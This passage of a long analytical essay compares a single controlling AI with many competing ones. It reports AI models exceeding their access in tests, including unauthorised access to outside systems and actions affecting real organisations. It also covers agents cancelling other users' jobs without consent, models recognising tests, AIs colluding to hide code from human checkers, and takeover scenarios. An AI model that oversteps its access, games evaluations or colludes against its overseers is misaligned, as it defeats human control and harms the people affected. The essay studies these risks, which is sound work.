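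This is a good argument that the peacekeepers need less wisdom, but a weaker one that they need less reliable control. The task may be narrow, but if an AI that can stop every army on Earth decided to do something other than keep the peace, people could not stop it. The author accepts that the plan could require a lot of alignment, and that a treaty may require even more than a war, since the signatories would be giving up the ability to resist.

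The most important objection came from defenders of Plan A, who argued that a longer pause might not help. They thought five years of studying expert-level AI could give people high confidence that it follows instructions and is not secretly working against them. They agreed that this would not solve the problems of strange concepts and superhuman persuasion. But they thought those problems might be inherent in any attempt to align a vastly greater intelligence with a human one, in which case another fifty years with the weaker AI might not solve them either.

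The author replied that five or ten years is only about two election cycles, too little time for voters to understand and accept what is happening, even if the scientists were right. The author also does not expect the present generation to solve the rest. People would raise children in a richer and safer world, and those children might be somewhat wiser. Later generations could use moderate genetic engineering, and some people might eventually merge with machines while others stayed roughly as people are now. Each generation would take the next step only when it wanted to. The plan then becomes to produce minds better able to solve the technical problem, rather than to solve it now. This might work, but it requires a military monopoly to last, and to remain benign, for a very long time.

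That makes stagnation a serious worry. One commenter expected current political or company leaders to care more about keeping power than about improving the world, and would sooner trust a thoughtful AI to govern during a long period of reflection. To prevent stagnation, the author proposes deadlines. The next increase in AI capability might come after 100 years and the first colonising ship after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it. Such deadlines would help if the public were too timid, but would do little about a ruler who cancelled the vote. If later generations never feel ready for superintelligence, the author thinks perhaps they shouldn't build it, and that expert-level AI with some narrow superhuman tools could provide most of what people want.

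Another worry was that the peacekeeping AIs might drift from their original values over the decades. The author would find it very surprising if AIs wise enough to have guided the world safely to superintelligence were too unwise to notice and stop their own drift. This is a fair comparison with Plan A, because an AI that drifts while its design stays fixed could hardly be relied on to redesign itself. But the proposal depends on peacekeepers that are not wise enough to build superintelligence. These AIs might drift without noticing, and they would control every serious weapon for a century.

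The proposal is closer to Plan A than the author's summary of the scenarios suggests. Plan A already stops for at least five years at about the level of AI that the peacekeepers would need, so the dispute is over how long to wait and whether the people who made the deal should be the ones to end it. The author also counts the American ending of *AI 2027* as a kind of war, because it involves trickery and a coup. That is a reasonable judgement of what happens to China, but it obscures the fact that China is defeated by accepting a treaty that its own AI recommends. The peaceful route that the proposal prefers is open to the same danger.

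Stopping at a fairly high level of AI does have one advantage over stopping today. If countries had dismantled their chip industries, a secret project with 100,000 advanced chips could give its owner a real military edge. The same project would matter much less if every major power already had expert-level AI, so the peacekeepers would have more time to find it.

### What a leading developer can show today

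All these plans require someone to establish, before handing over power, that an AI will do what its operators intend. The *Risk Report* from the AI company Anthropic (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to make a similar case about existing models. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser kinds. The limitations it lists include that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

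METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

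Their reason for agreeing does not apply to an AI that could create a singleton. A weak AI may be safe because it could not overpower anyone, but creating a singleton requires the ability to overpower everyone. Without limited capability, the argument rests on the part that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper one might have found better or worse evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

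Tests are a doubtful guide to an AI's behaviour if the AI recognises them. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that the model's awareness of being tested weakened the assessment of its alignment. This is a particular problem for an AI that will enforce a treaty. People can test it repeatedly in simulated crises, but it will have real power over them only once, and it may be able to tell the simulations from the real case.

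Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. But a peacekeeping AI would also need wide access and permission to do things that safeguards normally block.

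Developers can also have trouble finding out what their AI has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic came across the fourth case only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four cases again, and no others that were as bad.

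The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude models' conduct, because no human staff could read 9.2 million transcripts. The peacekeepers would produce far more transcripts, and their operators would depend even more on AI to monitor AI. Using a different AI as the monitor would help if it neither shared the first one's faults nor colluded with it.

The evidence from November concerns how quickly the problem is growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research, which might give one project a decisive lead. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,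 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI's own help. A developer whose AI improves this quickly has less time to study each model before the next one replaces it.

Outsiders have less evidence than METR did. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to withhold such evidence. Two states negotiating over a shared enforcer would have a stronger reason, because each would need to let the rival it most feared inspect its best AI before that rival could trust it.

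## How controlling one AI differs from controlling an economy of AI users

A world government and a bakery that both use AI to manage their money must each get their AI to do what they intend. A method that made a very capable AI serve one operator faithfully would help them both, and to that extent Christiano was right that a singleton and an economy of AI users face the same control problem.

The bakery also faces other problems. Somebody else trained its AI, the AI has to make deals with other people's AIs, and all these AIs together may cause an outcome that none of their operators wanted. Whether these problems are part of the control problem or separate from it is partly a matter of definition. A singleton would remove only some of them.

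### One or many on each side

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat the use of AI as delegation and classify it by how many humans delegate to how many AI systems. The humans come first in the label, so "single/multi" means one human stakeholder with several AIs. An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI to treat it as one person.

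| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | A household has one AI look after its savings. |
| Single/multi | A company has one AI buy supplies, another set prices and a third plan deliveries. |
| Multi/single | Rival states share one AI that enforces a treaty between them. |
| Multi/multi | Thousands of investors trade on one exchange, each through their own AI. |

The company's AIs can each do their job well and still work against one another, for example if one stops ordering flour on the day another advertises cheap bread. The states that share an AI have to agree on its instructions and on who may switch it off. No investor on the exchange can decide these things for the others. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted and American share prices plunged within minutes.

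A singleton can fall under any of the four headings. A dictator with one AI is the single/single case. A world republic whose provinces disagree about what to ask of a shared AI is closer to multi/single. A ruler who governs through a million AIs is a single/multi case, with the same difficulty as the company but on a larger scale. A singleton can even involve multi/multi delegation, since people who all obey one enforced moral code may each use their own AI.

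Critch and Krueger doubt that the single/single case would last long. Once one operator can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share in it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this expectation the multiplicity thesis. A singleton could prevent the sales and the imitation, but it could hardly prevent disagreements among its own officials.

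If the thesis is right, progress on the simplest case can do harm. Suppose a developer learns to make AI obedient and immediately sells a million copies to a million customers. The developer tested only one AI with one customer, so nobody knows what a million of them will do together. Critch and Krueger still regard alignment between one person and one AI as the first and simplest prerequisite for everything else, a view close to Christiano's. They are less sure what "aligned" should mean for a collection of AIs. It could mean that each AI serves its own operator or that the collection serves people as a whole, and a collection might do the first without doing the second.

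### Depending on whoever trained the AI

Few people in an economy of AI users will train their own AI. In the March 2016 exchange, Wei Dai worried that a trainer's AI might cheat its users, and that several AIs might conspire against them. Even if nobody robbed the users, they might fall behind while others claimed the resources of space.

Christiano compared this dependence to people's reliance on cars they do not understand, and replied that a different AI design would not end it. A household that distrusts its savings AI and switches to another cannot inspect the new one either, so it still depends on a developer. Some designs have the developer's engineers help run the AI day to day, but Christiano saw no fundamental difference between trusting a company's software and trusting both the software and the staff who keep it running. If AI control worked, he expected courts and governments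 to serve people better than before, if anything.

The comparison with cars only partly holds. A driver who knows nothing about engines still notices when the car breaks down, and crash investigators and rival manufacturers understand engines well. But a household whose savings grow by 4% a year when they could have grown by 6% may never find out. It would need an auditor with an equally good AI, preferably from another developer, and a court willing to act on the auditor's findings.

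A multipolar world is more likely to have that auditor than a singleton that both supplies the AI and runs the courts. The gap between trainers and users is therefore a poor argument for a singleton. The gap exists wherever most people use AI trained by a few others, and it is somewhat less of a problem when users can choose among several developers.

### A merger offer with a deadline

Bargaining between AIs is more distinctive of the multipolar case. Dai described a case where an AI receives an offer to merge with another AI, and its owner can neither evaluate the offer safely nor risk a delay.

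Suppose that at nine in the morning, the AI of a much larger competitor offers to replace itself and the bakery's AI with a joint successor. The successor would run both companies and give the bakery's aims a weight of 30%. The offer expires at noon. The competitor's AI is making the same offer to other bakeries and needs only one partner, and any bakery that misses out will face a stronger rival.

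The baker has three hours to decide whether 30% is fair, which depends on forecasts that only the AIs can make. Whether the successor keeps the bargain depends on its program, which the baker can't read. Even studying the offer closely may be unsafe, because a very capable AI wrote it and could have written it to persuade. The baker would also have to specify the bakery's aims permanently, and most people have never worked out their aims in a form they would want a machine to pursue forever.

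An AI that always asks its owner before a big decision would leave the baker to guess or miss the deadline. An AI that rejects all such offers might slowly lose the business to competitors that accept them. To decide well on its own, the AI would need to understand what the baker wants well enough to trade it away permanently, which is a much higher standard than obedience. The AI of an established singleton could meet a lower standard, because it could ask its operators and wait ten years for the answer.

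Some arrangements could soften the dilemma. The bakery's AI could propose a joint venture that ends after a year unless the baker renews it. It could ask for a successor that first helps the baker work out what the bakery's aims are, and only then gives those aims their 30% share. The competitor's owners may be just as confused as the baker, so both sides might welcome a law that voided any such merger unless the human owners had a month to consider it. Consumers already have similar cooling-off periods for some purchases.

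A singleton could enact that law on its own, while separate states would have to coordinate to stop companies from moving their mergers to the country with the shortest waiting period. The AI would propose the reversible deal and tell the baker honestly why the deadline is dangerous, and it would have to be under control to do either reliably.

### Obedient companies and a ruined world

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several stories in which AI technology ends the human race through ordinary business, without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

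In the first story, software firms sell an AI assistant that improves managers' decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they need nothing from anyone else. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. In one variant, countries that regulate them strictly have to relax their rules or lose importance. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

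In another variant, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers, and everyone still dies. Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives the process, regardless of who takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it can be easier to divert the whole group than one member. Making one company's AI obedient, or shutting it down, might similarly achieve little. Critch values work on individual AIs, but he also wants research on how to reduce the pressure and make dealings between companies more cooperative.

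Christiano could not see why the shareholders in these stories fare so badly. Competition explains why a company would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as possible. But a company whose AI served its shareholders would do the same and still let them decide how to use the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, such an AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as other AIs worked to secure electricity for factories. Long before that, it would explain to the board where things were heading and ask for help reaching an agreement with other companies.

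Critch answered with a more detailed account of how an obedient AI might lead to that outcome. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to make more decisions without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

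Christiano would call this AI misaligned. In his view, an AI that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. An owner ought to be able to stop checking for a while and still get the property back on request. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and he warned against rounding a number very close to one up to one, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation describes a company only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. A board that spoke to its AI even once a year could correct many of them.

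Part of this disagreement is over what counts as AI control. Solving AI control by Christiano's demanding standard removes most of the danger in Critch's stories, but that standard is harder to meet than one that only requires an AI to follow a board's orders. Under a looser standard, developers could reach "obedient" AI sooner, but the events in Critch's stories could still happen.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much efficiency would be lost by continuing to serve human ends in a competitive world. Christiano thought the loss would be very small, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected that early on, those who wanted only more power could quickly outgrow everyone else.

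Another participant in the discussion doubted that so many parties would need to agree. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that unregulated competition would kill everyone, including them, a handful of governments could stop that competition, and could accept large losses to do so while staying ahead of smaller countries. The participant conceded that this might fail if AI let tiny states or firms match the great powers before those powers acted.

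This reply is strong against the story of the automated companies, because that story unfolds slowly enough for someone to give a warning. It is weaker against what Critch calls a flash war, in which two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons and promise to answer any attack with total destruction, and a false alarm starts the war. One reader suggested that this could happen even with faithful AIs, if governments overestimate the AIs' military judgement, the AIs sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and the fighting then moves too fast for anyone to intervene. The response was that an AI powerful enough for such a job should be able to forecast the risk. That is likely if the AI is better than people at everything, but governments may hand the job over earlier, to an AI that is excellent at most tasks and poor at dealing with enemies.

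Christiano did not expect control to end war. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, he imagined a nuclear war in a future that changes far faster than the present. To humans, it would look as though crazy AI had started the war. To the AIs, it would be one of many coordination problems their civilisation had faced over what felt like generations. He compared asking whether AI was to blame to asking whether a nuclear war would be the industrial revolution's fault. On this view, people now should get the handover to AI right and leave later dangers to a civilisation better able to handle them.

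A singleton that controlled every major weapon would have no equal to fight in a flash war. It could also order all the boards to keep meeting. Its ability to coordinate would give it these advantages over a multipolar world, but would not make an AI chief executive honest in those meetings.

Critch considered the multipolar danger greater. He estimated a 10% or higher chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and a chance of about 3% or less that a single power would take over the world. These are one researcher's estimates from 2021, and they depend heavily on whether companies and governments would heed a warning.

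### Institutions that stop needing people

Christiano suggested in 2016 that the most interesting change AI would bring to economics and politics was that human labour would become irrelevant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this change could permanently deprive humanity of power even if no AI ever tried to seize it.

On their account, people keep economies and governments roughly in line with human interests deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly make what people want and have earned the money to buy. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a similar reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, people earn less, strikes lose their force,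 and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.

Losses of human influence in one area lead to losses in another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich by today's standards while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy to purposes that don't benefit humans. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

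The best answer, which a critic gave in an online discussion of the paper, is that people who have power usually want to keep it. Shareholders, directors and ministers have good reason to ask an AI whether a proposed reform would leave them powerless. An honest AI would tell them, and they would vote against the reform if it would. Selfishness is therefore enough to keep some humans in charge, even if nobody cooperates.

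A defender of the paper replied with a simple model in which two teams of humans and AIs compete. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds that its humans must remain in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its humans to lose power. But the second team's AI can make the same moves as the first, as long as its humans ultimately decide how to use what it wins. It also has to keep them alive, but this would take only a small share of a powerful AI's resources, since feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1% of the world's output today. If keeping humans in charge has no other drawbacks, the second team should win about half the time. It will win less often if human control makes its AI slower or weaker.

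The critic's argument is convincing about some humans, but maybe very few. Shareholders' AIs would look after shareholders, and most households own little. The critic accepted that this should not comfort a typical person. Another reply was that even powerful people have less freedom than they seem to. A prime minister spends much of the day serving the needs of the state, and an AI supervised by the state might decline to explain how to overhaul the state.

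Reversing course could also be difficult, for two reasons Christiano gave Filan. First, people who stop delegating to AI may have nothing comparably efficient to delegate to. Second, in a world with, say, 10 billion humans and 100 billion AIs of human ability, the AIs can stop the humans from changing their minds. Only the first reason applies if the AIs are perfectly obedient, since a company that stopped using AI would still have to compete with others that kept using it.

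*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment might well bring down governments or cause enough unrest to interrupt that progress. People would then have a chance to change course, though they might use it badly.

A singleton would help with only part of the problem of controlling an economy of AI users. It could tax automated companies and pay everyone an income, and the companies could not escape by moving abroad. It could also order all companies to slow down at once, so that none lost business to the others. But a ruler who no longer needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to look after them, and nobody can emigrate from a singleton. If a few shareholders and their AIs already held most of the power, a singleton might only make their position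 permanent.

### One agent for each user, or one for all

These arguments concern AIs that do not exist yet, but researchers can already observe on a small scale what happens when each user has a separate AI. In 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of these separate AIs with a single AI that serves everybody, called a coordinator.

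In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each want a fix merged into shared software before a deadline. The third is a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving another patient's appointment. In the fourth, groups of 4 to 16 people place a food order or make a booking together, and one of them has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

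Paliskara and colleagues ran most scenarios 20 times in each arrangement and scored the outcome for the group. The separate agents could message one another in some runs but not in others. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model took part in every setting. The scores below are the two Claude models' averages in three of the settings, with Opus 5 first. The budget and software scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

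| Setting | One agent for all | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Shared software | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, scores in the computing budget setting fell sharply, to 7% and 2%. In the clinic, silent agents did at least as well as talking ones with every model but one. The agents could all read the same patient notes, so they had another way to share information.

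The agents failed in several ways. As the groups that shared a budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which Opus 5 never did. For the shared orders, somebody almost always sent the special request to the agent that completed the purchase, but in roughly a third to a half of the runs, that agent paid before receiving it.

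The late messages are a coordination failure between agents that were otherwise doing their job. Other failures look more like failures of control, since an agent that never acts is no use to its own user. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs in the fourth setting, agents also made unfounded claims about people. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate what would happen if many operators each had a perfectly obedient AI, but it shows that the same model can serve people much worse when each of them has a separate copy.

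Fairly simple changes closed much of the gap. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to find same-day visits for urgent patients, act on information from relatives, and finish each booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above their coordinator. For the computing budget, groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value, but the largest groups did not. For the shared orders, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when rerun with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% when rerun without it.

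Similar instructions might have improved the coordinators too, so these results do not show that teams are better. They suggest that a common rule can provide much of the coordination that a common agent would, which fits Bostrom's view that a shared code can solve coordination problems without a central ruler. But Paliskara and colleagues caution that such a rule or lead may not exist where agents meet in shared workspaces. Somebody has to introduce it, and a clinic can do this for its own calendar far more easily than anyone could for the world economy.

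The study has other limits. Language models helped write all the scenarios. Claude models judged whether agents had consented or made things up, and nobody checked their judgements against human ones. The main scores came from the simulations' own records. The shared software setting had only three scenarios. The coordinator saw all the users' requests, and those requests left room for sensible compromises. Rival companies or states would have reason to hide their plans from a shared agent or lie to it, and their aims might leave much less room for compromise.

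The coordinator is also far from being a singleton. In Critch and Krueger's terms, it is one AI with several human stakeholders, and it manages a single budget or calendar. It cannot stop the researchers from buying computing elsewhere, and the clinic could replace it at any time. It never had to defeat a rival or defend its position. A singleton could also have many agents and no coordinator. OpenAI used a large number of agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a world government might use far more to run its police, courts and tax offices. The government would then have to make sure that these agents acted when they should and read one another's messages before acting.

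## Whether several AIs would be safer than one

If a singleton relies on a single AI and that AI stops doing what its operators intend, nobody else has anything strong enough to correct it. If there were several powerful AIs, the others might notice the fault, resist it, or at least limit the damage. This is a reason to think a singleton would make control harder, even though it would free its operators from competition.

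*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that asks for more work on decentralised futures, argues that one organisation holding all the most capable technology would be a single point of failure. It could lose everything in one accident, and it would be an obvious target for attack or extortion. It would also probably spend less effort on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) than developers and users around the world would, so a deceptive AI could more easily go unnoticed. Users have often found problems in released AI models that the developers' own tests missed. The essay also lists the dangers of having many powers, such as wider access to biological and cyber weapons and a constant risk that one AI will attempt a takeover, and finds the two sets of risks hard to compare.

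The argument concerns the number of AI systems, though, and a singleton is defined by the number of agencies at the top. A world government could order ten AIs from ten teams and have each look for faults in the others. The essay's engineering example also works under a single owner. In seL4, the core of a very secure operating system, each component can use only the memory and other resources for which it has explicit permission, so an attacker who breaks into one component does not get access to the rest. A singleton could build its AI on the same principle, but no outside power could overrule it if the people in charge of the checks were at fault.

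### Ten chances instead of one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare one AI with many in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future once power-seeking AI exists. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. Sharing humanity's values is a different standard from obeying an operator, but the arithmetic is the same. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas if a large population survives, about 10% of them will be aligned. The philosophers think people would probably do better with the large population because some powerful AIs would advocate for them. People might also have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

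If each of ten AIs has a 0.1 chance of being aligned, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, compared with 0.1 for a single AI. But if all ten come from one training method that either works every time or fails every time, the chance is 0.1 again. And if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, all ten need to be aligned, which has a chance of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the AIs are independent.

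Now suppose training is much better and each AI has a 0.9 chance of being aligned. At least one of ten independent AIs is almost certain to be aligned, but the chance that all ten are is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If people need all ten to be aligned, they would be much safer with one AI.

| Aligned AIs needed | Ten independent AIs, 0.1 each | Ten independent AIs, 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.65 | 0.9999999999 |
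| At least six | 0.00015 | 0.998 |
| All ten | 0.0000000001 | 0.35 |
| *One AI, or ten that succeed or fail together* | *0.1* | *0.9* |

Correlation between the AIs therefore lowers the chance of success when one aligned AI is enough and raises it when all ten must be aligned. Real AIs would fall between full correlation and independence. Suppose there is an even chance that the ten succeed or fail together and an even chance that they are independent. If each AI has a 0.1 chance of being aligned, the chance of getting at least one aligned AI is about 0.38. If each has a 0.9 chance, the chance that all ten are aligned is about 0.62.

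The original thought experiment also depends on the AIs' flaws being independent. If every AI has the same flaw, a population of a thousand contains no friendly ones instead of a hundred.

The number of aligned AIs needed depends on what a misaligned one can do. If it can only steal money, nine aligned AIs can probably catch it and repair the damage. If it can release an engineered disease before anyone has a vaccine, they may be too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss a similar problem in computer security. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer. Better defences would therefore reduce the number of aligned AIs needed.

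The AIs also have to survive one another. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second must finish its defence before then. A single AI takes over if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI is 15 days behind, and a defence takes 3 days. The second AI is ready on day 18, and both survive. If an attack takes only 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AI has no chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect that preparing an attack will take less time than preparing a defence, and less time than the lag. If they are right, the outcome they consider safer is also the less likely one.

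If several AIs do survive, they may keep fighting, and people could die as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer. If the risk of a war that kills everyone were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. That is better than relying on one AI with a 10% chance of being aligned, but much worse than relying on one with a 90% chance.

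### How alike the failures are

Ten AIs from ten companies may not be independent, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four choices and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

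Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together.

The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes research in which AI judges preferred models that made mistakes like their own, which is a problem for anyone who wants one AI to judge another. The researchers also found that models' blind spots become more similar as the models become more capable. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that people take agreement between several AIs as a sign of reliability, but AIs also agree when they make the same mistakes.

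These studies don't show that disobedience is equally correlated. An AI that gives a wrong answer may be trying its best, and two AIs with the same mistaken belief about chemistry could still have different aims. But the studies make it unreasonable to assume that AIs will fail independently just because they have different makers. They also found that errors become more correlated as AIs become more capable.

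### Using AIs to check one another

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can get trustworthy answers from a group of AIs even if they trust none of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that some systems suggest answers while others, with different training and opposed goals, look for errors and deception. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies the idea to large projects. If a government wanted to protect a city from floods, competing AIs would draft plans, and others would compete to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, and specialised AIs would carry it out in small steps while separate systems monitored the budget and schedule.

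In a group like this, a deception succeeds only if every critic keeps quiet, so one honest critic might be enough to stop it. If ten critics each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a deception, all ten will miss or conceal it about once in a thousand times, but ten copies of the same critic might do so half the time because they could all fail together.

Drexler therefore gives a lot of attention to what makes collusion easy or hard. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and succeed even if some of them refuse to join. It is hardest among many different AIs that have opposed objectives, communicate only through narrow channels, and make one decision at a time without remembering the last. Designers often have other reasons to choose the second arrangement. For example, variety improves the answers, and a fixed model with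 no memory of past cases gives more stable results.

One honest critic is useful only if people can recognise that it is right. A dishonest critic could denounce the best flood plan, and the ministers might not be able to tell which side to believe. But if a critic says a particular wall is weak, engineers can test that wall, which is easier than judging the whole plan.

Drexler's proposal gives little support to a multipolar world, because somebody has to impose the conditions. One government can decide which of its AIs may talk to each other and what they may remember, but nobody could decide this for the AIs of five rival powers. Those AIs would be few and perhaps similarly trained, and they would negotiate with one another every day for years, which is close to the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion. A singleton might find it easier to keep its AIs apart, provided its leaders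 wanted honest advice.

### Whether the AIs would side with one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks such checks would fail once the AIs were intelligent enough. He would expect twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They could trust one another's promises because they could predict one another's behaviour, perhaps by reasoning about one another's programs. People could not follow that reasoning and would have no way to join the agreement.

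In one of his examples, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer could hide code in the machine for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would see this and approve the design. The two AIs have different goals, but both prefer half the universe to whatever people would let them have.

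*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that the AIs could ally without reading each other's programs. Suppose two colonial powers that hate each other arrive in the same territory, and a local leader tries to play them off against each other. The colonists share a long history and meet each other far more often than they meet the leader. They soon find out what the leader has offered, make each other better offers, and divide the territory. On this view, the parties that can negotiate fastest and most precisely get the best terms, whether or not they like each other.

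AIs might have that advantage over people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) guesses that they would exchange pieces of their internal representations directly, instead of reducing a complicated idea to a word. They could also agree within seconds on things people might not bother to negotiate, such as the price of using a copyrighted picture in a blog post.

Christiano disagreed with much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected the first powerful AIs to be too messy to understand one another by reading code, so they would have to watch one another's behaviour, using much the same tools as people. He also thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on both the claim that the AIs would want to cooperate against people and the claim that developers could not train them to act as useful checks anyway. He argued that developers can keep adjusting an AI critic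 until it raises objections that hold up, even if it would gain by staying silent.

The second reply works as long as developers can tell which objections are valid. Once they can't, training rewards the critic for objections that merely sound convincing, which is the same problem the family with the reward button had. Christiano thought that checking work was much easier than producing it in almost every field, so he expected developers to keep this ability for longer than Yudkowsky expected. He agreed that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were already running somewhere, people would have very little chance of keeping control.

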